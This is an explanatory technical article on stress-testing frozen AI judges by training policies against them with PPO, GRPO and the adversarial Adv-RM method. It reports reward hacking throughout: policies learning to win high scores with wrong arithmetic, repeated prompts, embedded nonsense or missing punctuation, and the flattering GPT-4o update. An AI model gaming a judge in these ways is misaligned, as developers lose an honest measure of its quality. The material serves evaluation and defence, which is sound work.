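# Stress-testing a fixed AI judge by training a policy against it with PPO

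## Why a judge that tests well can fail in training

In language model training, a judge is a model that scores another model's outputs. Developers use judges to assess qualities that no simple program can check, such as whether a summary is faithful or a reply is helpful. The score often serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, which shifts a model towards the outputs that scored highly. Training can therefore reinforce whatever the judge wrongly rewards. In a stress test, the tester searches for such errors by freezing the judge, training a small model to raise the judge's score, and recording where the score keeps climbing while true quality stalls or falls. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model, is a long-established choice for this training.

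### The policy, the judge and the gold standard

The policy is the model being trained. At each step, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the judge scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores derive from human preferences, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback when they derive from another model's preferences. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes these two methods as still the predominant way of training where nobody can check quality directly.

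A judge can be either a reward model or an ordinary language model. A reward model returns a number. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula for the probability that answer A beats answer B: exp(score A) / (exp(score A) + exp(score B)). Only the difference between the scores matters, so equal scores mean a 50% chance and a lead of 1 means about 73%. An ordinary language model reads an answer and returns a verdict. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, for instance, Wang (2026) asked the judge whether a solution's final answer was correct and turned the relative weight of its "yes" and "no" into a score. Liu and colleagues use one term for both kinds of judge, and both can fail in the same way.

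Detecting that failure requires a gold standard, a separate measure of true quality that is not used to train the policy. It can be an answer key, human ratings or a stronger model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a large reward model in place of human raters.

Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which raising the judge's score no longer raises the gold standard, or lowers it. The same thing can happen when a school ranks its teachers by their pupils' test results. At first the teachers explain the subject better, and both results and knowledge improve. Over-optimisation begins when they turn to drilling test technique, which raises only the results. Eventually they drop every topic the test leaves out, and knowledge falls while results keep rising. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how,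 in a run against a fixed reward model, the model's own score almost always rises, while true quality improves at first and then often declines.

The general principle is Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later.

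Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, by the same measure. An over-optimised policy still scores well with the judge on new prompts, so checking the judge's score on held-out prompts won't reveal the problem. Detecting it takes a different measure, and one that covers the behaviour that has gone wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that endorsed nearly anything a user told it, and withdrew the update three days later. Part of the reward had come from a reward model built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and by Lambert's account that signal overpowered the others in training. Offline benchmarks looked good and test users preferred the new version. A few expert testers thought it felt off, but no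 evaluation in the release process tracked flattery.

### What an accuracy test leaves out

Researchers usually test a judge on answers whose quality is already known. The benchmark by Malik and colleagues is a careful example, with 1,865 prompts in six domains, including mathematics, factuality and safety. Most prompts come with four answers, one of them correct. Twenty models, and in some cases people, wrote the answers. The judge's accuracy is the share of prompts on which it scores the correct answer highest, so guessing yields 25%. The best judge in the published ranking reached 84%.

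A judge is tested on a fixed set of answers collected beforehand. During training, the policy generates the answers, and each update changes the distribution it samples from, which is why the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats distribution shift as a central concern of RLHF. After several hundred updates, the judge is grading kinds of answers that nobody collected for the test. The distribution also shifts towards answers the judge scores highly, because each update favours them.

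A high accuracy figure can hide a flaw that matters in training. Suppose a judge accepts one kind of worthless answer every time, and the policy, before training, produces that kind once in a hundred answers. In a test on a thousand of the policy's answers, this flaw would lower the judge's accuracy by one percentage point, say from 98% to 97%. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) drew 256 answers at each step of its training runs, which used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. At that batch size, the judge would give two or three undeserved rewards per step, or 768 over a run of 300 steps. That total assumes the worthless answer never becomes more common, but rewarding it makes it more common.

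Accuracy can also underrate a judge. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful, though some errors do the trained policy no harm and a few even help it. A judge can therefore score lower because of mistakes that wouldn't matter in training, while a rare but damaging mistake barely affects its score.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran an early and fairly clean experiment on the assumption behind accuracy tests. They trained ten reward models from one base model, flipping a different share of the labels in each one's training data so that the models learned different amounts of noise. Each reward model was the gold standard in turn, with the other nine as judges, which made 90 pairs. They then optimised a policy towards each reward model, once with PPO and once with best-of-N, which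 samples N answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one the judge scores highest. For each pair, they measured the gain in gold-standard score from optimising towards the judge, as a share of the gain from optimising towards the gold standard itself.

The rank correlation between a judge's accuracy and that share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean that accuracy put the outcomes in perfect order. These are moderate correlations, although Wen and colleagues call the relation weak. More troubling, judges of similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality. The figures deserve some caution because the 90 pairs reuse the same ten models and the judges differed only in label noise, which is a milder kind of error than real judges make.

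Wen and colleagues also tried to make the test a better predictor of training outcomes. Taking the test answers from the model that training would change did not consistently help. The correlation between accuracy and outcome rose slightly for PPO but fell for best-of-N, perhaps because that model's answers show where training starts and not where it ends. The quality of the test answers mattered more. Accuracy best predicted the outcome of PPO when the test compared very good answers with middling ones, and the outcome of best-of-N when it compared middling answers with poor ones. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO's stronger optimization, which moves the policy toward high-scoring answers, so that the judge's reliability on those answers matters. Nobody has a sample of those answers before training.

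Accuracy tests are still useful. Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark gave a useful signal for PPO, and a judge that cannot tell good answers from bad ones will not train a good policy. But they also found that the best judge depends on the training set-up, and that a policy can perform much worse when its reward model comes from a different family of base models than its own, so the top-ranked judge won't necessarily train a good policy. Newer judges still have this problem. When Lyu and colleagues compared two of them on hard problems, training exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one run.

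### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Two equally accurate judges can produce different results when a policy is trained against them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law that can help explain this difference, and Gao and colleagues apply them to reward models.

- Regressional: whoever selects for an imperfect measure also selects for the noise in it.
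- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds, as when longer answers were better throughout the judge's training data but stop being better beyond the lengths found there.
- Causal: measure and goal go together only through some third thing, so that acting on the measure leaves the goal behind, as when informative answers tend to be long and a policy pads its answers without informing anyone.
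- Adversarial: an agent with goals of its own manipulates the measure.

Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to cause the adversarial kind of failure, and warned that their results might not hold for models capable of it.

The regressional kind is the only one that no design can avoid, and it has simple mathematics. Let the judge's score be true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with a given score, the expected true quality is

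score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If quality and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so a policy whose answers score 2 points higher with the judge should be 1 point better in truth. The other point comes from selecting answers that the judge happened to overrate. If the noise has three times the variance of the quality, the expected true gain from the same 2-point increase is only 0.5 points.

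But the fraction stays above zero however noisy the judge is, so a higher score always predicts higher quality, even if only slightly, and true quality never falls. If the gold standard falls while the judge's score rises, regressional Goodhart with normal noise cannot be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues saw such falls and concluded that either the noise has a different shape or another mechanism is at work. They attributed the falls mainly to extremal Goodhart.

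*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome of optimising a measure depends on the tails of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, that is, on how often very large errors occur. The paper separates a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The strong form is more likely when the tails are long. If a judge occasionally overrates an answer by more than any real difference in quality could justify, its highest scores will mostly go to answers it has overrated in this way, and an answer picked for its extreme score may be worse than one picked for a good score.

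Accuracy measures how often a judge errs, but not how large its errors are or whether they fall on the kinds of answers a policy will learn to produce. In the normal case, accuracy is enough to tell how much of the apparent gain is real. By a formula that Wen and colleagues derive for this case, a judge with equal variances picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time, and half of its apparent gain is real. Actual judges did not follow this pattern. When Wen and colleagues plotted their pairs under best-of-N, some showed almost no decline in the gold standard as optimisation went on, while others of similar accuracy showed a clear decline.

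### What a stress test yields

A stress test trains a policy into that region and tracks both the judge's score and the gold-standard score over the course of training. In one of Wang's GRPO runs, a policy of 1.5 billion parameters was trained on grade-school math with rewards from a judge of the same size, which saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Over 150 steps, the share of the policy's answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 0.78 to 0.99, while the share that was correct fell from 0.61 to 0.43. When Wang trained the same policy with the answer key as the reward, its accuracy rose by about five percentage points, so the training recipe could improve accuracy and the judge's reward caused the decline.

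When the curves reveal a problem, a developer can read the saved answers to find out what went wrong. Wang prints one that a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted with a score of 0.82 out of 1. The solution is fluent, and every step is right except the last addition, which gives 31 instead of 41. After finding an example like this, a developer can look for similar ones, add them to the judge's training data, or have a program check the arithmetic.

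The result concerns one judge under one attack. When Wang trained the same policy against the 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 0.66 to 0.78 and accuracy ended where it began. Size alone doesn't determine how many wrong answers a judge will accept. Against a smaller policy, three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families came to accept very different shares of the wrong answers, from about half to nearly nine in ten. The attack is also specific to its starting policy, prompts, algorithm and number of steps. PPO would yield the same kinds of output as GRPO, because both sample answers from the current policy and reinforce those that the frozen judge scores highly, but it might not reach the same flaws at the same step.

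## The PPO test, step by step, on a small budget

In a PPO test of a frozen judge, the policy answers prompts, the judge scores the answers, and PPO updates the policy. This loop repeats a few hundred times. The code is nearly the same as for ordinary RLHF, and with a small policy it can run on one graphics card. The reward determines what the run tests. A tester can use the judge's score unchanged, which imitates ordinary training, or reward the policy specifically for answers that the judge overrates.

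### One turn of the loop

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. For a language model, an action is the choice of one token (a word or piece of a word), and the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an OpenAI experiment in which models learned to summarise Reddit posts, and recorded more than 20 details that affect such a run. With their settings, one iteration goes like this:

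1. Draw 512 prompts from a shuffled pool.
2. Let the current policy write one answer to each, and store the probability it gave to every token.
3. Let the frozen judge score each finished answer. The score counts as a reward for the last token. An answer that breaks off without an end marker gets a fixed score of −1.
4. At every token, subtract a KL penalty: β times the logarithm of the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. Huang and colleagues set β to 0.05.
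5. Estimate each token's advantage with a value model.
6. Update the policy and the value model in four passes over the batch, then discard the batch and return to the first step.

The fixed score for unfinished answers is important in a stress test because this kind of reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the end marker. Without the fixed score, a policy could raise its reward by never finishing, and the tester would wrongly report this bug in the test as a flaw in the judge.

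Huang and colleagues also turned off dropout, which randomly disables units during training. With dropout on, the same weights give the same token a different probability each time, which distorts both the KL penalty and PPO's comparison of old and new probabilities. Dropout inside an adapter would cause the same problem.

The value model is a network that predicts, at each token, how much reward the rest of the answer will bring. Its error at one token is

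δₜ = Rₜ + γ·V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where sₜ is the prompt with everything written before token t, V is the value model's prediction, Rₜ is the reward at token t, and γ discounts later rewards (here it is 1, so it has no effect). Suppose the judge gives scores between 0 and 1, and the value model expects 0.60 before a certain phrase and 0.85 after it. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the phrase earns 0.25, because it made a good score more likely. The advantage adds up the errors from that token onwards, with weights that shrink:

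Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + …

Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.95, which gives a prediction error 14 tokens later about half weight. That suited their summaries, which were at most 53 tokens long. In a longer answer, the judge's score has a weight of less than 1 in 28,000 for a token 200 places before the end, so the training signal for early tokens comes almost entirely from the value model's predictions. Setting λ to 1 removes the decay but makes the estimates noisier.

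A poor value model therefore weakens the attack. Huang and colleagues started theirs as a copy of the reward model, so from the first step it could predict fairly well which answers would score highly. A tester whose judge is a language model giving verdicts usually has no reward model to copy. The tester can instead start the value model from the policy's weights with a new output layer, but its first predictions will be of little use.

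### The clipped update

The simplest policy-gradient method raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others, once per batch. Generating text is slow, so it is tempting to take several passes over the same batch, but Schulman and colleagues report that this often leads to destructively large updates. PPO permits several passes by removing the incentive to go far in any one of them. It maximises

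L(θ) = average over all tokens of min[ ρₜ(θ)·Âₜ , clip(ρₜ(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Âₜ ].

Here θ is the policy's trainable weights, and Âₜ is the estimated advantage of token t. The ratio ρₜ(θ) = π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability the policy now gives token aₜ divided by the probability it gave that token when it generated the batch. The clip function limits this ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.2.

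Clipping limits a token's term in the objective only when the change in probability has improved that term. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and an advantage of +2. Raising its probability to 0.12 lifts the ratio to 1.2 and the term to 2.4. At 0.15 the unclipped term would be 3, but the clipped term is still 2.4 and the objective uses the smaller of the two, so the policy gains nothing from the further increase. With an advantage of −2, the incentive to lower the probability ends at 0.08. But if that token has become more likely, say 0.15, the smaller term is the unclipped −3, so the update still lowers its probability.

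Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same objective with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, worse than random. The method carried over to language models, but these scores do not, because they come from small networks moving robot limbs. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a replacement, starts from the clipped objective and describes it as an approximation that takes less computation than strictly limiting how far each update may go.

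Clipping limits how much the policy changes in each update, not its total change over the run, which the KL penalty controls. A token that the policy chose 1% of the time could reach about 95% after 25 updates if each raised its probability by 20%, which is within the permitted range, because 1.2 to the power of 25 is about 95. This is useful for a stress test because the policy can change a lot in a few hundred steps without training becoming unstable.

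### Where the penalised run is heading

With the penalty, training maximises the average of the judge's score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting policy gives to answer y for prompt x, r(x, y) is the judge's score, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A short calculation shows why. For any policy π, the penalised objective equals β·log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The policy cannot affect the first term, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective peaks where the divergence is zero, at π itself equal to π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *Unifying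 ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same solution for human-preference rewards and for automatic checks of correctness, since only the source of r differs. It holds equally for any frozen judge.

We can use the formula to estimate how much a penalty restrains the policy. Suppose the starting policy produces a worthless kind of answer 1% of the time, and the judge scores it one point above everything else. At β = 1, the ideal solution produces it 2.7% of the time. At β = 0.2 the share is 60%, and at 0.05, the value used by Huang and colleagues, it is almost exactly 100%, because exp(20) is nearly half a billion. An answer that the starting policy can never produce still has zero probability, whatever its score.

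The strength of the penalty at a given β also depends on the scale of the judge's scores. Some judges return scores between 0 and 1, a range of only one point, whereas the scores of the smallest reward model in the experiment by Huang and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. No run of a few hundred steps reaches the ideal solution, but it does show the direction in which the policy is moving.

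Two of the runs by Huang and colleagues, both with one-billion-parameter policies, accidentally became stress tests. The policies drifted about 50 and 85 nats from the starting policy. At β = 0.05, the penalty for this drift subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points, which was less than the gain in the reward model's score, so both runs succeeded by the training objective. But GPT-3.5, used as an outside judge, preferred the policies' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and when Huang and colleagues read the output, they found words run together without spaces.

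### GRPO: a group average instead of a value model

Most judge experiments of 2026 use GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO removes PPO's value model, partly to save memory, because that model is usually about as large as the policy. The value model is also hard to train, since the reward arrives only at the last token and the model has to predict it at every earlier one.

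Within the group of answers to one prompt, the advantage of answer i is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and every token of the answer gets that same number. The clipped objective stays as it is. The KL penalty moves out of the reward and into the loss, where it no longer enters the calculation of advantages.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and the judge accepts only one, which happens to be wrong. The mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.6 and the other seven get −0.4 each. In a group of 64 with a single acceptance, the accepted answer's advantage would be +7.9. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives rare successes a large weight, which helps a run pick up a flaw that the policy finds only occasionally. If the judge accepts all eight answers, every advantage is zero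 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

If its value model is accurate enough, PPO can give extra credit to the specific phrase that changed the judge's verdict, whereas GRPO gives every token in the answer the same credit. This is one reason the two algorithms may find the same flaw in the judge at different training steps.

GRPO saves memory compared with PPO but needs more answers per prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. At that rate, a batch of 512 answers covers only eight prompts, while PPO with one answer per prompt would cover 512. This is a real drawback for a test meant to find flaws across many topics.

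### What fits on one graphics card

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) gives the memory arithmetic for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which would not train on a 32 GB card even though its weights take up only 3 GB. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this accounting. Each parameter needs 2 bytes for the weight and 2 for its gradient, the direction in which training should move it. Another 4 bytes hold a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 hold two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimiser. That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or 24 GB for the model. A separate value model of the same size takes another 24 GB. A frozen model of that size needs only its weights, or 3 GB.

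An adapter avoids most of this. LoRA, the common type, freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 4.2 million. An adapter for the whole model might have 20 million parameters, which take up about 0.3 GB at 16 bytes each.

The adapter's second saving is that the run no longer needs a frozen copy of the starting policy. An ordinary run keeps that copy to compute the starting policy's probabilities for the KL penalty. But a policy with an adapter differs from the starting policy only by the adapter, so switching the adapter off gives the starting policy again. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses this method.

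The value model can share the frozen weights too. It needs only some trainable weights and an output layer, called a value head, that turns the network's internal state into one number. Using a single adapter for both the policy and the value head takes the least memory. Schulman and colleagues describe how to train shared weights by subtracting the value model's squared error, times a coefficient, from the clipped objective. Santacroce and colleagues compared one shared adapter with two separate ones on a 7-billion-parameter model and four datasets, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. Against all the other methods, the version with two adapters had an average win rate of 55.5% and the version with one had 46.5%, lower than the same model before any PPO. They suspect that sharing amplified PPO's instability. A second adapter takes another 0.3 GB, but a tester who leaves it out risks mistaking a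 failed PPO run for evidence that the judge is sound.

For a policy of 1.5 billion parameters and a judge of 7 billion, the sums are:

| Part | Full training | With adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 24 GB | 3 GB frozen, 0.3 GB adapter |
| Value model | 24 GB | 0.3 GB adapter on the same frozen weights |
| Starting policy for the KL penalty | 3 GB | none (adapter switched off) |
| Frozen judge | 14 GB | 14 GB |
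| Total | 65 GB | about 18 GB |

In the small version, the judge takes up more than three quarters of the memory. If the judge is the same model as the starting policy with a different prompt, it doesn't need a separate copy in memory. Santacroce and colleagues also needed only one base model, but they did this by training the policy and the reward model together on shared weights before PPO began. That reduced the memory for a 7-billion-parameter model from 53 GB to 16 GB, but it does not help someone testing an existing judge.

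The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results stored during the forward pass. For 1.5 billion parameters and 32 texts of about a thousand tokens, Rajbhandari and colleagues put them at 60 GB. Storing only some and recomputing the rest cuts this to about 8 GB but increases computation by a third. Processing 16 texts at a time would reduce it to about 4 GB, and the run would just fit on a 24 GB card if the texts were also generated in small batches.

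A policy trained with adapters can still find a judge's flaws. When Santacroce and colleagues trained such policies on questions from the website StackExchange, the policies learned to repeat their own answers despite several attempts to prevent it. The paper cites this dataset as a case of PPO exploiting the reward model.

A shorter run also saves compute. Huang and colleagues trained on a million answers, or about 1,950 batches. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used 3,000 PPO steps for a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, and 6,000 against its largest reward model, because the policy improved more slowly against that model. Wang's GRPO runs took 150 steps, and those of Lyu and colleagues took 300. A few hundred steps is at the short end of this range, but it is enough to find flaws that the policy meets early and often.

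### A judge that reasons

A reward model needs only one pass over an answer, while a reasoning judge, the kind Liu and colleagues studied, generates an analysis before its verdict. Generation is already the slow part of the loop. When Santacroce and colleagues timed PPO with adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model, they could fit only one answer at a time, and inference took 17.2 seconds per answer and the weight update 1.5. With four answers at a time, in the version with one base model, inference took 4.9 seconds per answer and the update 1.6.

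By a rough count, a judge that reasons at length can use more compute than the policy being trained. Reading or writing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and a full training pass takes about six per token. If a 1.5-billion-parameter policy writes 500 tokens and trains on them four times, it needs 1.5 trillion operations for writing and 18 trillion for training. A 7-billion-parameter judge that reads those 500 tokens and writes 1,000 of its own needs 21 trillion, slightly more than the policy's total of 19.5 trillion. A reward model of the same size would need only 7 trillion and would skip the slow step of writing text. In an adapter run the judge's share is larger still, because training the policy takes fewer operations when its original weights are frozen. Making the policy smaller therefore saves little once the judge reasons at length, so the tester has to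 reduce the number of answers or the length of the judge's reasoning.

### Rewarding the failure itself

When the judge's score is the only reward, a good answer rated 0.9 gets the same reward as a worthless one rated 0.9. Training therefore doesn't favor bad answers, and the policy improves as long as writing better answers is the easiest way to raise the score. Such a run shows what would probably happen if a developer trained on this judge, but it may miss many of the judge's flaws.

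Searching directly for flaws in the judge requires a reward that favours bad answers with high scores. The training loop therefore needs a separate way to measure answer quality. Where an answer key exists, a program can check answers against it. For open-ended answers, a second model can score quality, and the policy earns a reward when the judge's score is high and the second model's score is low.

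Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, built their method, Adv-RM, on this idea. They first considered rewarding disagreement alone, measured as the spread between the two models' scores. But two models can disagree about how good an excellent answer is, so they settled on this reward:

- J(x, y) − w·S(x, y), if J(x, y) is greater than T(x);
- J(x, y) − C, otherwise.

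J is the score from the judge under attack and S is the score from the second model, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold T(x) is the average score the judge gives to the starting policy's answers to prompt x, and C is a constant large enough that an answer scoring below T(x) always gets a lower reward than one scoring above it. The weight w was 8, 10 or 12, so a low score from the second model affected the reward far more than a high score from the judge.

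The attack needs both the threshold and the unequal weights. Without the threshold, and with w = 10, gibberish that both models score at −3 would get a reward of 27, more than the 21 for a real exploit that the judge scores at 1 and the second model at −2. With equal weights, an excellent answer that the judge scores at 3 and the second model at 1 would get the same reward as a suspicious one with scores of 1 and −1. In an experiment with a known gold standard, the attack succeeded on 93% of the training prompts, compared with 16% without the unequal weights and zero without the threshold.

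Adv-RM trains the policy with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that has no value model. RLOO samples several answers to each prompt, four in this case, and compares each answer's score with the average score of the others. The reward is a single number per answer, so PPO could use it at the scoring step without any other change, though the success rates might differ.

After training, a filter keeps only the answers that pass the threshold and have a combined score J − w·S at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy's answers. If the starting policy's combined scores are normally distributed, only one in forty of its answers would get through. Without the filter, the success rate in the experiment was 73%.

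### What Adv-RM found

In the experiment with a known gold standard, that standard was a reward model with 70 billion parameters. It labelled the training data for two 8-billion-parameter reward models that differed only in their random seed. One was the target and the other was the second model. Under the strict criterion, an attack succeeded if the target scored the answer above the starting policy's average while the gold standard scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 new prompts. A policy trained only on the target's score for 150 steps, three times as long as was best for its quality, succeeded on 1.3%. Adv-RM had four tries per prompt, but four independent tries at 1.3% would still succeed on only about 5% of prompts. Bukharin and colleagues found that many of the over-trained policy's answers were good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

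They then attacked three large reward models that ranked near the top of a standard benchmark at the time. Here an attack counted if the reward model scored the adversarial answer higher and the evaluators preferred the ordinary one. Four evaluators compared 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced which answer. They confirmed the attack in 100% of cases for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for its 340-billion-parameter model. For policies trained on the score alone, the figures were 20%, 24% and 18%. One reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to others, and those on the two Nvidia models did not transfer to each other.

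For the 70-billion-parameter model, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, while DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. A tester relying on Llama alone would have thought the attack mostly unsuccessful. Part of the gap between people and the language models may come from a stricter rule for the models, which had to give the same preference with the two answers in either order. Bukharin and colleagues also suspect that the examples fooled these evaluators.

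Bukharin and colleagues then used the same examples as training data. They paired each adversarial answer with an ordinary, above-average-scoring answer to the same prompt, and marked the ordinary answer as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it, and repeated the procedure. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the examples are too similar to each other.

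Policies trained on the hardened reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on ordinary ones. In the experiment with a known gold standard, their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later and less. The hardened model scored 84.0% on the accuracy benchmark and the ordinary one 83.3%, so the benchmark gave little indication of how differently policies would train on them.

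The adversarial policy had 8 billion parameters, and one attack took 12 hours on 16 Nvidia A100 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. The complete procedure, with two rounds, took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. The reward works with a policy of any size, though a small one may write less convincing failures.

### Disagreements are not always errors

Adv-RM rewards the policy for finding answers on which two models disagree, but the models can disagree when the judge is right and agree when it is wrong. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the policy never learns to exploit a mistake both models make. The reward even drives the policy away from such mistakes. Suppose both models overrate long-winded answers and score one at +2. With w = 10, that answer gets 2 − 10 × 2 = −18, while an unremarkable answer that the judge scores at 0.1 and the second model at 0 gets 0.1. Two reward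 models trained on the same human preferences will often share such a bias, and ordinary training would exploit it. Training the policy on the judge's score alone can therefore still expose the bias, as long as the gold standard does not share it.

In the opposite case, the judge is right and the second model is wrong. The policy gets the most reward where the second model's score is lowest, and some of those scores will be too low. This is one possible reason people did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks on the largest reward model, though some of those pairs may have been ties. The retraining step labels every adversarial answer as the worse one without human review. If a fifth of 1,000 pairs were not real errors, about 200 labels would be wrong or meaningless.

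Disagreement between the two models tracks quality better when it is large. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between disagreement and the gold standard's score on the starting policy's answers, but a correlation of −0.70 on the adversarial answers, where disagreement was much larger. This supports the filter, which discards answers in the range where disagreement is uninformative. It also counts against the opposite use of disagreement in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which lowers the reward whenever several reward models disagree. On ordinary answers that penalty may be mostly noise, although the paper found that it helped overall in PPO runs.

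A second model from another developer, trained on other data, should share fewer errors with the judge than a copy of the judge trained with a different random seed. The chosen model cannot also serve as the gold standard, because the policy has been trained to lower the score that model gives. Bukharin and colleagues used people and two additional language models to check the attacks on existing reward models. Replacing the second model with an answer key largely removes this problem, since a wrong answer that the judge accepts is an error regardless of how any other model scores it.

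## Measuring where the judge's score and true quality part

The main result of a stress test is the point where the judge's score and the gold standard separate. Errors in the gold standard move that point. The choice of horizontal axis also matters, because the ranking of two judges can reverse when the tester plots scores against KL divergence instead of training steps.

### Answer keys, human ratings and stronger models

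An answer key is the easiest gold standard to use, since a program can check every answer against it. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the program compared the last boxed number in a solution with the reference answer, and the policy never received the result. A blind check by hand agreed with the program on 195 of 200 answers. The other five were correct but had no boxed number.

Such programs usually err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at least 99% of the answers that rule-based mathematics checkers accept are correct, but that the checkers accept only 86 to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35 to 58% of correct answers.

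When the checker rejects correct answers, the judge looks worse than it is. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, and that the judge accepts all of them plus 80 of the 400 wrong ones. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 20%. If the checker rejects a tenth of the correct answers, it counts 460 answers as wrong. The judge accepted 140 of those, so its false-positive rate appears to be about 30%.

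The checker's error can also grow during training, when the policy changes its format. In Wang's GRPO runs with the smallest judge, most answers in the first 50 steps had the expected marker before the final number, but at most 2% did in the next 50. A checker that required the marker would have recorded a collapse in accuracy. Wang's program took the last number whenever the marker was missing. Even so, a closer check found 17 mistakes by the program among 300 answers that it had marked wrong and a judge had accepted, all from runs where the format drifted.

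Grading against an answer key also leaves out the reasoning, so a correct result reached through faulty steps counts as good. Most of the qualities that developers need a judge for, such as helpfulness, have no answer key.

Human ratings cover those qualities, but many are needed. Estimating how often people prefer the trained policy's answers, to within three percentage points either way, takes about 1,000 comparisons, so doing this at 20 points along a run takes 20,000. Raters can also only judge what they see. Gao and colleagues recall a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

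A stronger model needs only computing time and can score open-ended answers, but it may share the judge's errors. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on its own verdicts with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, which took no part in the training, accepted 57% of the policy's wrong answers at the start and 77% afterwards. Zhou's figures imply that using this larger model as the gold standard would have shown the share of correct answers rising from about 65% to 80%. By the answer key, the share stayed at about 20%.

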